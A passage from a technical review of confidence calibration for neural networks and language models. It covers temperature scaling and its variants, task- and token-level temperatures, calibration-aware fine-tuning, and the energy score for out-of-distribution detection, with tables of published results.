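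Some researchers minimise ECE directly. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) did this for Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about latitude and got T = 3.3. ECE is a less stable target, because a tiny change in T can move a cluster of answers into another bin and make the ECE jump. Clarté and colleagues avoid tuning T to ECE because it is not a proper loss.

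### From Cox to the 2017 study

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted β to yes-or-no forecasts as a test of calibration. A value below 1 meant that the probabilities "vary too much", which would now be called overconfidence, and a value of 1 meant no fault of this kind. In 1999 John Platt fitted two numbers, a slope and an offset, to turn the scores of support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) into probabilities. Platt scaling with an offset of zero is temperature scaling for two classes. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised the softmax temperature in 2015 through distillation, in which a small network learns from the softened probabilities of a large one.

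The method owes its present popularity to Guo and colleagues, who knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. They tested 19 pairings of network and dataset, using six image datasets and four text datasets. The networks included ResNets and DenseNets, the leading image classifiers of the time. Some of their ECEs, in per cent, were:

| Dataset and network | Unscaled | Temperature | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
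|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes), ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| Birds (200 species), ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.0 | 21.13 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes), ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
| 20 News (articles, 20 topics), averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.1 |
| Reuters (articles, 8 topics), averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

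Temperature scaling fits only one number, yet it lowered the ECE in every pairing except Reuters, where there was little to correct. Guo and colleagues slightly overstated its success when they wrote that it beat all other methods on the image tasks. On a dataset of car models, for instance, replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin gave an ECE of 1.74%, compared with 2.35% for temperature scaling.

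Guo and colleagues explain the overconfidence by starting from the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident. On new images, this makes the probabilities less accurate but doesn't necessarily cause more classification errors. In one ResNet, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose. Deeper and wider networks tended to have higher ECE, as did networks trained with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

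### Why more flexible corrections often lose

Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b before softmax, where W is a fitted matrix and b a list of fitted offsets. It includes temperature scaling as a special case, but it performs poorly in the table because it overfitted the held-out set. For K classes it has K² + K numbers to fit, which is 10,100 for CIFAR-100, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out images. The ResNet's test error rose from 27.83% to 38.77%. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, W would need ten billion entries.

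Vector scaling gives each class only its own multiplier and offset. In the 2017 experiments, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which suggests that most of the miscalibration in those networks came from a single scale shared by all classes.

Dirichlet calibration, a variant from 2019, applies the matrix to log-probabilities and penalises large off-diagonal entries and offsets. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, found that this penalty was not enough. Their own version fits a temperature first and then lets the matrix depart from it, with penalties that weaken as the held-out set grows. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy changed as follows (negative numbers are improvements):

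| Network | Temperature | Plain matrix | Dirichlet | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | +35.361 | +0.400 | −0.608 |
| LeNet-5 | −0.134 | +8.204 | +0.166 | −0.273 |

The structured matrix gains almost nothing over a temperature on the ResNet, but it doubles the improvement on LeNet-5, the older five-layer network. The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect such cases. Even with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves of different widths, the ideal correction includes the square of the logit, and a temperature can only rescale the logit.

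*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in nearly 2,000 experiments on image and tabular data. Structured matrix scaling ranked first on average among the methods for three or more classes, while plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on temperature scaling. Methods such as matrix scaling never did significantly worse with log-probabilities than with raw logits, even though softmax discards any constant added to all the logits. The benchmark contains no language models, so these results may not hold for them.

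### The only linear rescaling that keeps every prediction

Even without overfitting, a matrix can change the model's answer. Offsets alone can do this. In the earlier example, adding 3 to the logit of Lyon raises it from 2 to 5, above the 4 for Paris. Temperature scaling is the only correction of the form Wz + b that is sure to keep the top choice.

Mattei and Loureiro's proof for three or more classes uses ties, which the correction must also preserve.

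1. If all the logits are 0, every class ties for first place. The corrected logits are then just the offsets, so the offsets must all be equal.
2. Give three classes i, j and k a logit of 1 and the rest 0. The corrected logits of i and k must tie. Now set j to 0 as well, and i and k must still tie. The contribution of j to i must therefore equal its contribution to k, and the same goes for any other choice of classes.
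3. If all the logits are 1, every class must tie again. This forces the extra weight that each class's logit has on its own corrected logit to be the same number, β, for all classes.
4. If only one class has a logit of 1, that class must win, so β is positive.

Each corrected logit is therefore β times the original plus an amount common to all classes. Softmax is shift-invariant, so the common amount has no effect and the correction reduces to temperature scaling.

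The theorem is a good reason to prefer a temperature when fitting on a small held-out set couldn't improve the model's answers. It doesn't show that keeping every answer is best. Vector scaling, which can change answers, cut the error of a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 from 26.45% to 26.25%, though it raised the error of some other networks. The theorem also doesn't rule out nonlinear corrections, such as a temperature that a second network computes separately for each input.

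### How newer networks changed the picture

Guo and colleagues found that the modern networks of 2017 were overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families. Some of the newest and most accurate, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. They kept this advantage after temperature scaling, so the overall scale of their logits doesn't fully explain it. Using up to 300 times as much pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration, and Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) points out that the term "deep neural network" had come to cover different designs, training methods and test data.

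Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that the direction of the error had also changed. Three newer image models were underconfident on familiar images, which calls for a temperature below 1. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094, worse than the 0.038 of an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

The ranking of models by expected calibration error (ECE) can depend on the number of bins used to compute it. When Minderer and colleagues compared one family of networks after temperature scaling, the more accurate networks had lower ECE with some numbers of bins and higher ECE with others. Bins with few examples give noisy estimates of accuracy, which inflates the ECE, and the inflation is greater for less accurate models.

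### When one temperature is not enough

A single temperature can correct overconfidence or underconfidence that all inputs share, but it fails when some inputs need more confidence and others less. For example, a model might give 80% confidence to every answer in a two-option test, half geography and half arithmetic, but get 95% of the geography right and only 65% of the arithmetic.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Temperature needed |
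|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Arithmetic | 0.80 | 0.65 | 2.24 |
| Both together | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The fitting procedure returns T = 1, which leaves confidence unchanged. The overall ECE is zero, even though confidence differs from the subject's accuracy by 15 percentage points on every question. Expectation consistency gives the same T because average confidence already equals overall accuracy. With a separate temperature for each subject, confidence would be 0.95 for geography and 0.65 for arithmetic, and the AUROC for detecting errors would rise from 0.50 to 0.73. This gain comes from using each question's subject, which a single temperature doesn't take into account.

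A fitted temperature can also fail to match confidence to accuracy when new inputs differ from the held-out examples. If the yes-or-no model with T = 2.12 gets harder questions and its accuracy drops to 60% while its logits stay the same, its scaled confidence will still be 80%. That is too high, but closer to its accuracy than the unscaled 95%.

Temperature scaling can make an underconfident model's calibration worse if its accuracy later falls. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence but is right 90% of the time, so fitting gives T = 0.63 and raises its confidence to 90%. If accuracy then falls to 75%, the scaled confidence is 15 points too high, while the original 80% would have been only 5 points too high.

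Hekler and colleagues observed this when they fitted temperatures on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage. For EVA, one of the three underconfident models, scaling helped on clean and mildly damaged images. But it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of damage and by 0.034 at the highest. The more elaborate corrections they tried also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels.

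## Temperature scaling for language models after post-training

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer, often with reinforcement learning. Pretrained models are often fairly well calibrated, but post-training tends to make them overconfident. Most researchers who study temperature scaling for language models are trying to correct this overconfidence.

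### Tokens, meanings and where the temperature goes

When a model answers a four-option question with a single letter, good next-token calibration means that its confidence in the answer is also well calibrated. This doesn't hold when the model answers in words, because the answer's probability is split among different wordings.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure semantic calibration by sampling 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouping them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, however they are worded, the confidence is 0.7. In a semantically calibrated model, the largest group's answer is correct for 70% of the questions with a confidence of 0.7.

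How to fit a temperature depends on the answer format. Multiple-choice questions can be treated as ordinary four-class classification, using only the logits of the letters A to D at the answer position. Softmax over these four logits, each divided by the temperature T, gives the confidence, and the fitted T is the value that minimises the cross-entropy of the correct letter.

For short free-text answers, *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) has the model write an answer, then take the question and answer together as input and predict "Yes" or "No" for whether the answer is correct. The label is "Yes" if the answer is close enough to a reference on a measure such as ROUGE-L. The temperature applies to the "Yes" or "No" token, so it calibrates the predicted probability that the answer is correct, not the probabilities of the words in the answer.

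A free-text answer has no single token to calibrate, so Lamb and colleagues fit the temperature by minimising a loss over all the tokens of the reference answers. They then sample new answers at this temperature and group them by meaning. The fitted temperature can therefore change which answers appear. Because the fit improves token probabilities without taking account of meaning, experiments are needed to show whether it also improves confidence in meanings.

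### Why pretraining can calibrate whole answers

Pretrained models are surprisingly well calibrated on the meanings of their answers, given that pretraining doesn't explicitly reward this. Nakkiran and colleagues trace this calibration to the training loss. If a model's top answer is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, the model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by about 0.64 and renormalising. This would lower its confidence to 60% and reduce cross-entropy by 0.023 nats per question.

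If we write the factor as e^τ, the slope of the loss at τ = 0, where nothing has changed yet, is

dL/dτ = confidence − accuracy

over the questions at that level of confidence. The loss is convex in τ, so no factor can improve it if confidence equals accuracy, and some factor can if the two differ. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result: a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a separate factor for each level of confidence, would lower its loss.

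The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that pretraining picks up any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Whether this improvement is easy depends on the question, because the model writes one token at a time. To make Paris answers less likely, it has to change the probability of the first word, before it has written anything. The weight of each candidate token must change by the factor

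1 + (e^τ − 1) × g

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the top group if the model continues with that token. In the example, "Paris" has a g of 1 and its weight shrinks to 0.64 of its old value. "Rome" has a g of 0 and keeps its weight. "The" might lead to either city, so its factor lies in between. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model which can compute g needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment. If the model cannot predict where its answer is heading, the argument gives no reason to expect calibration.

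This leads to three predictions. Pretrained models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration may fail after reinforcement learning, which does not minimise cross-entropy. It may also fail when the model writes out a chain of thought, because the model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it.

The same account helps explain why image classifiers behave differently. Their developers care about classification errors and often keep training after the test loss starts to rise, as it did for the ResNet that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises.

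### What post-training and written reasoning change

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and other families. They used two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct, mostly at competition level). Each prompt contained five examples in the desired answer style, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought.

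| Model and style of answer | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, phrase or sentence | Well calibrated in nearly all experiments |
| Pretrained, chain of thought | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Size made little difference to pretrained models that answered directly. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

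Three related Mistral models with 7 billion parameters help show which part of post-training harms calibration. The first was only pretrained. The second was also trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The third had both stages and was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make a model favour the one that people preferred. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two, trained only to minimise cross-entropy, were better calibrated. This is what the theory predicts, but the evidence comes from a single lineage of models.

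The underconfidence with chains of thought arises because confidence is the share of chains that give the winning answer, while accuracy depends only on which answer wins. On a grade-school problem, 30 of 50 chains might reach the right answer while the others are spread over various wrong ones. The right answer wins the vote on almost every such problem, so accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is only 60%. A user who samples a single chain for this problem still has a 40% chance of a wrong answer.

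Nakkiran and colleagues also checked whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answer. For pretrained Qwen models of five sizes, they trained a small add-on to give the final answer to a GSM8K problem without any reasoning. Each add-on was trained to match its model's own distribution of answers, right or wrong. Where the match was close, the model was also well calibrated. The check doesn't require correct answers, so a developer could use it to predict poor calibration before labelling any data. However, they tested it on only one family of models and one dataset.

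Researchers already knew that post-training could damage calibration when this theory was proposed. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report with first observing it. But *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already described the same problem in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer.

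Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that reflected their views would give it 70% of the pair's probability. Preference training tends to push that share higher. The effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the older Llama-2-7b-chat on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The reasoning model's ECE was much higher from the start and stayed high as the model repeatedly reviewed and revised its answers. Huang, Li and colleagues report only that the Llama 2 model's lower ECE did not exceed 0.7. An overconfident model's ECE cannot be higher than its error rate, so an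 ECE near 0.7 would mean that the model got at most about 30% of the questions right, which is close to guessing. Errors that large may be due as much to the prompts as to the training. The two models also differ in more than reasoning ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

### One temperature for the whole model

The simplest way to repair calibration is to fit a single temperature. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that T = 2.5 largely fixed an RLHF model's calibration on several tests. With two answer options, this temperature would lower a confidence of 95% to 76%. The paper also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not repair.

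Later results range from almost no improvement to a very large one, and much of the difference comes from the data used for fitting. These are three results for Llama-2-7b-chat on MMLU:

| Data for fitting the temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions with written responses | 0.298 | 0.270 |
| Questions from the other 56 subjects | 0.260 | 0.119 |
| Labelled questions from the same subject | 0.260 | 0.062 |

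The top row comes from *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), and the other two come from Shen and colleagues. Xie and colleagues pooled all subjects before computing the ECE, while Shen and colleagues averaged over subjects, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap between 0.270 and 0.119 is large for a method that fits one number in both cases.

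Xie and colleagues' explanation is that only a small part of a written response carries facts, but every token counts in the fit. For example, a model might write ten-token responses, with two possible tokens at each position and 95% confidence in each token it chooses. If it is right 95% of the time on nine of the tokens but only 80% of the time on the one that states the fact, overall accuracy is 93.5% and the fit gives T = 1.10. This lowers confidence in the fact only to 93.5%. Lowering it to the correct 80% would take T = 2.12. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the fit uses only the token that carries the answer.

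Fitting the temperature on better data cannot help, however, when some tasks need a higher temperature and others a lower one, as in the earlier example of geography and arithmetic. The post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested with chains of thought were underconfident on an easier set of mathematics problems and overconfident on a harder one. A higher temperature spreads the sampled answers more widely, which would reduce the overconfidence on the harder set but worsen the underconfidence on the easier one.

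Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one kind of data can worsen calibration on another. They fitted a temperature on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The ECE of a Llama 3.1 model rose from 0.178 to 0.251, and that of Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama 2, rose from 0.058 to 0.095. When they fitted the temperature on multiple-choice questions instead, the ECEs were 0.022 and 0.029. A single temperature could therefore calibrate these models well if the developers knew in advance what kind of question the models would receive.

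### Thermometer: a temperature for each task

Shen and colleagues designed Thermometer for tasks without labelled examples. It sets the temperature in three steps:

1. Run the language model on each question and keep its final features, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits.
2. Feed each list to a small neural network, which returns a positive number.
3. Average these numbers over all the questions in the task, and use the average as the temperature.

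The small network learns from other tasks that do have labels. In each training step, the algorithm picks a task at random, draws a batch of its questions and computes a temperature as above. It then adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy of the right answers at that temperature. A mild penalty favours temperatures near 1. The language model does not change, and the extra computation slows it down by only about 0.5%.

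To test Thermometer on MMLU, Shen and colleagues trained its network on 56 subjects and applied it to the remaining one, for each subject in turn. The average ECE of Llama-2-7b-chat fell from 0.260 to 0.078, and ECE fell on all 57 subjects. For comparison, the average was 0.062 with a temperature fitted on each subject's own labels and 0.119 with one temperature shared by all subjects. Thermometer also gave better results than a temperature fitted on fewer than about 30 labeled examples from the new subject.

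The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On 23 more varied tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, Thermometer and a shared temperature were within the margin of error of each other for the Llama model, although Thermometer won on 20 of the 23 with a different model, FLAN-T5-XL. On six sets of questions with free-form answers, using the "Yes" or "No" method, these were the average ECEs:

| Method | ECE |
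|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.127 |
| One temperature from other tasks | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted with the task's own labels | 0.029 |

Most of the improvement here came from using any sensible temperature. Thermometer also needs enough related tasks to train on. Its results on MMLU improved sharply as the number of training subjects rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that. A network trained with the 7-billion-parameter model transferred to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, which would save much of the work of calibrating a large model.

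Shen and colleagues also tried giving each question its own temperature instead of averaging over the task. The results were slightly but consistently worse. The network's estimate from one question is noisy, and averaging removes much of the noise.

### A temperature for each token

Adaptive temperature scaling instead computes a new temperature for every token. Xie and colleagues add one transformer layer, the basic building block of a language model. The layer takes the model's final internal states at the current and earlier positions as input and outputs one number. The method then multiplies all the logits at the current position by the exponential of that number. Xie and colleagues trained the layer on the same general instructions and responses they used for the single temperature.

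The training loss depends on whether the model's most likely token is right:

- if it is right, the loss is −(1 − α) log p(right token)
- if it is wrong, the loss is −(α/V) Σᵢ log pᵢ

where V is the size of the vocabulary and α a number between 0 and 1. When the top token is wrong, the target is a uniform distribution, so the loss always favours a higher temperature. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't guarantee this. If the right token is a close second, a lower temperature can raise its probability at the expense of the many tokens below it, and the model becomes more confident in its mistake.

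Whether minimizing this loss gives calibrated probabilities depends on α. With a large vocabulary and α = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the top token's probability equals its accuracy, if we ignore how the remaining probability is spread. With α = 0.6, it is lowest when a token that is right 80% of the time gets a probability of only 73%. By choosing α, Xie and colleagues therefore set the overall level of confidence partly by hand. They mainly used 0.5. Raising α to 0.6 lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.125 to 0.113 but gave worse results on TriviaQA.

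The table gives the ECEs for two Llama 2 chat models. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model and test | Unscaled | One temperature | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| 7 billion, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| 7 billion, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| 13 billion, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| 13 billion, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
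| 13 billion, TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

A Qwen chat model improved similarly on MMLU (from 0.141 to 0.050) and TruthfulQA (from 0.372 to 0.165), but hardly at all on TriviaQA (from 0.272 to 0.254). Both methods were fitted on general text, so the comparison is fair for a developer who has no examples of the task. It is of little use to a developer who has some, because a temperature fitted on questions like those in the test can do far better than 0.270.

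The larger model's result on TriviaQA also depends on the measure. Adaptive scaling is marginally better by ECE, but the single temperature is better by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right and 0 for wrong). The single temperature scores 0.185, while adaptive scaling and the unscaled model both score 0.200. Adaptive scaling brought the average confidence closer to accuracy in each bin but did not improve the individual confidences overall.

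Lamb and colleagues found that a single temperature worked better than either adaptive scaling or vector scaling over the whole vocabulary when they measured confidence in an answer's meaning. They tested post-trained Llama 3.1, Ministral and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short-answer questions. They argue that a flexible correction can lower its loss by fitting frequent filler words that are irrelevant to the answer, while a single temperature has to suit the whole sequence.

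Xie and colleagues blame filler words for the failure of a single temperature, and Lamb and colleagues blame them for the failure of adaptive ones. Both can be right, because filler pulls a single temperature towards the value that suits unimportant tokens and also gives an adaptive method many unimportant tokens to learn from. The outcome probably depends on how much filler the fitting data contain. The measurements also differed, as Xie and colleagues averaged the token probabilities of one written answer, while Lamb and colleagues compared groups of sampled answers.

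### Fine-tuning the model itself

Calibration-aware fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Xiao and colleagues further trained models that had already gone through RLHF or DPO, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, medical exams and elementary science. They trained the models to predict the correct answer letter with ordinary cross-entropy loss. They expected knowledge of the subject to greatly reduce confidence in wrong answers and only slightly raise confidence in right ones.

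They tested the result on new questions from the training sources and on ARC-Challenge, a science test that the training data did not include. Each cell lists the ECE on the training sources, then on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Before | One temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
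| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better than a single temperature on the familiar sources for all four models, and it also raised accuracy slightly. On ARC-Challenge, the single temperature did slightly better for Llama and clearly better for Vicuna. It is a strong baseline because it needed no further training of the model.

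A second version of the method also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. The algorithm sorts the questions into bins by confidence, computes the accuracy in each bin, and trains the model to move its top probability towards that accuracy. It then repeats these steps. This version raised the Llama model's accuracy on the familiar sources from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, well above the simpler version's 0.024. On ARC-Challenge, the model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%.

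Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to an accuracy threshold. They argue that a model below it can be perfectly calibrated without losing performance, while perfect calibration is impossible above it. They do not establish where this threshold lies. The trade-off probably reflects what this kind of training can achieve rather than a limit on calibration itself, at least when ECE is computed only for the top answer. In that case, a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy always gives an ECE of zero.

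### Bilevel optimisation

Four of the same researchers returned to the problem in August 2026. Jin and colleagues wanted calibration that would carry over to new kinds of question, so they set up training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to fine-tune the weights so that the right answers have low cross-entropy after each token's logit has received its own multiplier and offset. This is meant to protect accuracy. The outer problem is to choose those multipliers and offsets so that predictions on held-out questions have high entropy, which works against overconfidence.

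Solving the inner problem from scratch after every change to the multipliers would take far too long. Their algorithm, CALM, uses a shortcut:

1. Hold the multipliers and offsets fixed, take a few trial training steps, and record how far the training loss falls. A large fall means that the weights are still far from a good solution.
2. Find the direction that raises entropy on the held-out questions.
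3. If that direction does not also reduce the shortfall from step 1 by enough, add a push towards a lower training loss.
4. Move the weights, multipliers and offsets together in the combined direction, and start again.

In the main test, Jin and colleagues trained on Alpaca and measured ECE on multiple-choice questions. They used the same four models as the fine-tuning study.

| Model | Before | One temperature | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM | Accuracy before and after CALM |
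|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 66.8%, 64.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 44.7%, 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 59.7%, 59.0% |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 59.8%, 51.6% |

CALM had the lowest ECE for three of the four models, and the single temperature had the lowest for OLMo 2. The largest improvement, on Mistral, came with an eight-point drop in accuracy, and repeated runs on Mistral and Llama gave noticeably different results. When the training and test questions were both multiple-choice, the single temperature beat CALM on all four models, with ECEs of 0.022 to 0.059 compared with 0.038 to 0.253 for CALM.

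Calibration-aware fine-tuning did much worse in these experiments than in the earlier study. Its ECE was about 0.24 for every model, even when the training and test questions matched, compared with the 0.024 to 0.065 reported earlier. The two studies used different numbers of training examples and different training settings, so the method seems to be sensitive to these. A developer who used it would have to check the calibration afterwards on labelled questions, which could also be used to fit a temperature.

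CALM's outer objective raises entropy, which helps only if the model is overconfident. Because the objective doesn't use correct answers, it gives no signal for when confidence has fallen far enough. It would worsen the calibration of underconfident models, such as the post-trained models that solved GSM8K problems with chains of thought. CALM also still depends on labels, because Jin and colleagues chose its training settings by looking for the lowest ECE, which requires labels to compute.

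They also tested free-form answers, training on factual questions from PopQA and testing on those from TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that agreed in meaning. CALM lowered the average ECE over the four models from 0.085 to 0.067, while calibration-aware fine-tuning raised it to 0.111 even at its best setting. Nearly all of CALM's gain came from Vicuna and Mistral. They did not test temperature scaling, so it is unknown whether a single fitted temperature would have done as well with much less computation.

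## The energy score and how it differs from softmax confidence

Every correction described so far ends in a softmax probability, which discards the common level of the logits, whereas the energy score keeps it. Liu and colleagues proposed the score in 2020 to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the training data. For example, a network that sorts pictures of animals and vehicles has no right label for a photograph of a house number, and the score is meant to help reject such a picture before anyone relies on the network's label.

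### From the softmax denominator to an energy

An energy-based model gives every possible input x a single number E(x), its energy, and turns energies into probabilities by the rule

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible inputs. Low energy means a common input and high energy a rare one. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it covers every possible image or text. But Z is the same for all inputs, so it drops out when we compare two of them. If one input's energy is lower by 1, that input is e = 2.7 times as probable.

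The same rule works for the possible answers to one input. If answer y has energy E(x, y), its probability at temperature T is

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−E(x, j)/T)

This is softmax with each logit replaced by minus an energy, so Liu and colleagues define the energy of an answer as minus its logit. Physicists turn a denominator like this one into a single energy, called the free energy, by taking its logarithm and multiplying by −T. The result is the energy score:

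E(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For the question about the capital of France, the log-sum-exp at T = 1 is 4.185, so the energy is −4.185. A detector then needs only an energy threshold, with no further training of the model. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs have energies below it.

### One identity links the two scores

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log-sum-exp, and at T = 1 the log-sum-exp is minus the energy. For the top token this gives

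log p_max = z_max + E(x)

The log of the softmax confidence is therefore the energy score plus the top logit. For "Paris", this gives −4.185 + 4 = −0.185, which is the log of 0.831. At temperatures other than 1, the sum must also be divided by T.

To see how the scores differ, write r for the amount by which the log-sum-exp exceeds the top logit, here 0.185. It depends only on the gaps between the top logit and its rivals, and it grows when the rivals are strong. The two scores use it with opposite signs:

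- log of softmax confidence = −r
- minus the energy = z_max + r

Raising the logits of competing answers lowers softmax confidence, but it also lowers the energy, which makes the input look more familiar. Suppose input A has logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and input B has four logits of 3. Softmax confidence is 0.95 for A and 0.25 for B. The energy is −4.05 for A and −4.39 for B, so B counts as the more familiar input even though the model gives all four answers the same probability.

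Which sign works better has to be tested. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the two scores with the largest logit alone, which leaves r out. Energy had the lowest FPR95 on MobileNetV3, a small image network, but the largest logit worked better on a Swin Transformer.

Liu and colleagues use the identity to argue against softmax confidence. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The argument is sound if familiar inputs do have higher top logits, but the algebra cannot establish that they do.

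### What the temperature does in an energy score

In an energy score, T sets how much the lower logits count. The sum always lies between two limits:

z_max ≤ −E(x) ≤ z_max + T log K

where K is the number of classes or tokens. As T approaches 0 the limits meet, and the score ranks inputs by their largest logit. At very high T, minus the energy is close to T log K plus the mean logit. The first part is the same for every input, so the ranking follows the mean. For the four cities, whose logits have a mean of 1.75, the values are:

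| T | Minus the energy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.010 |
| 1 | 4.185 |
| 2 | 5.092 |
| 100 | 140.390 |

Subtracting 100 × log 4 = 138.629 from the last figure leaves 1.761. The choice of T affects how inputs A and B rank. A has the larger top logit and B has the larger mean logit, so their order by energy score reverses at about T = 0.73.

At high temperatures, softmax confidence instead ranks inputs by the top logit minus the mean logit. This may explain why high temperatures helped softmax detect unfamiliar images in earlier work but did not help energy. When Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000, the energy score's FPR95 rose, and they recommend leaving T at 1. A temperature fitted for calibration is not necessarily the right T for an energy score, because it is chosen to make probabilities match accuracy.

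### Does energy track how common an input is?

Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the input". If so, a low energy would mean the input is common. They support this description with a definition and a claim about training.

The definition treats the logits as describing inputs and answers together:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

Summing over the answers gives p(x), and taking logarithms at T = 1 gives

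−log p(x) = E(x) + log Z

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives this derivation and shows that log Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by density. This holds only for the density assumed in the first line, which the derivation does not connect to how often inputs occur.

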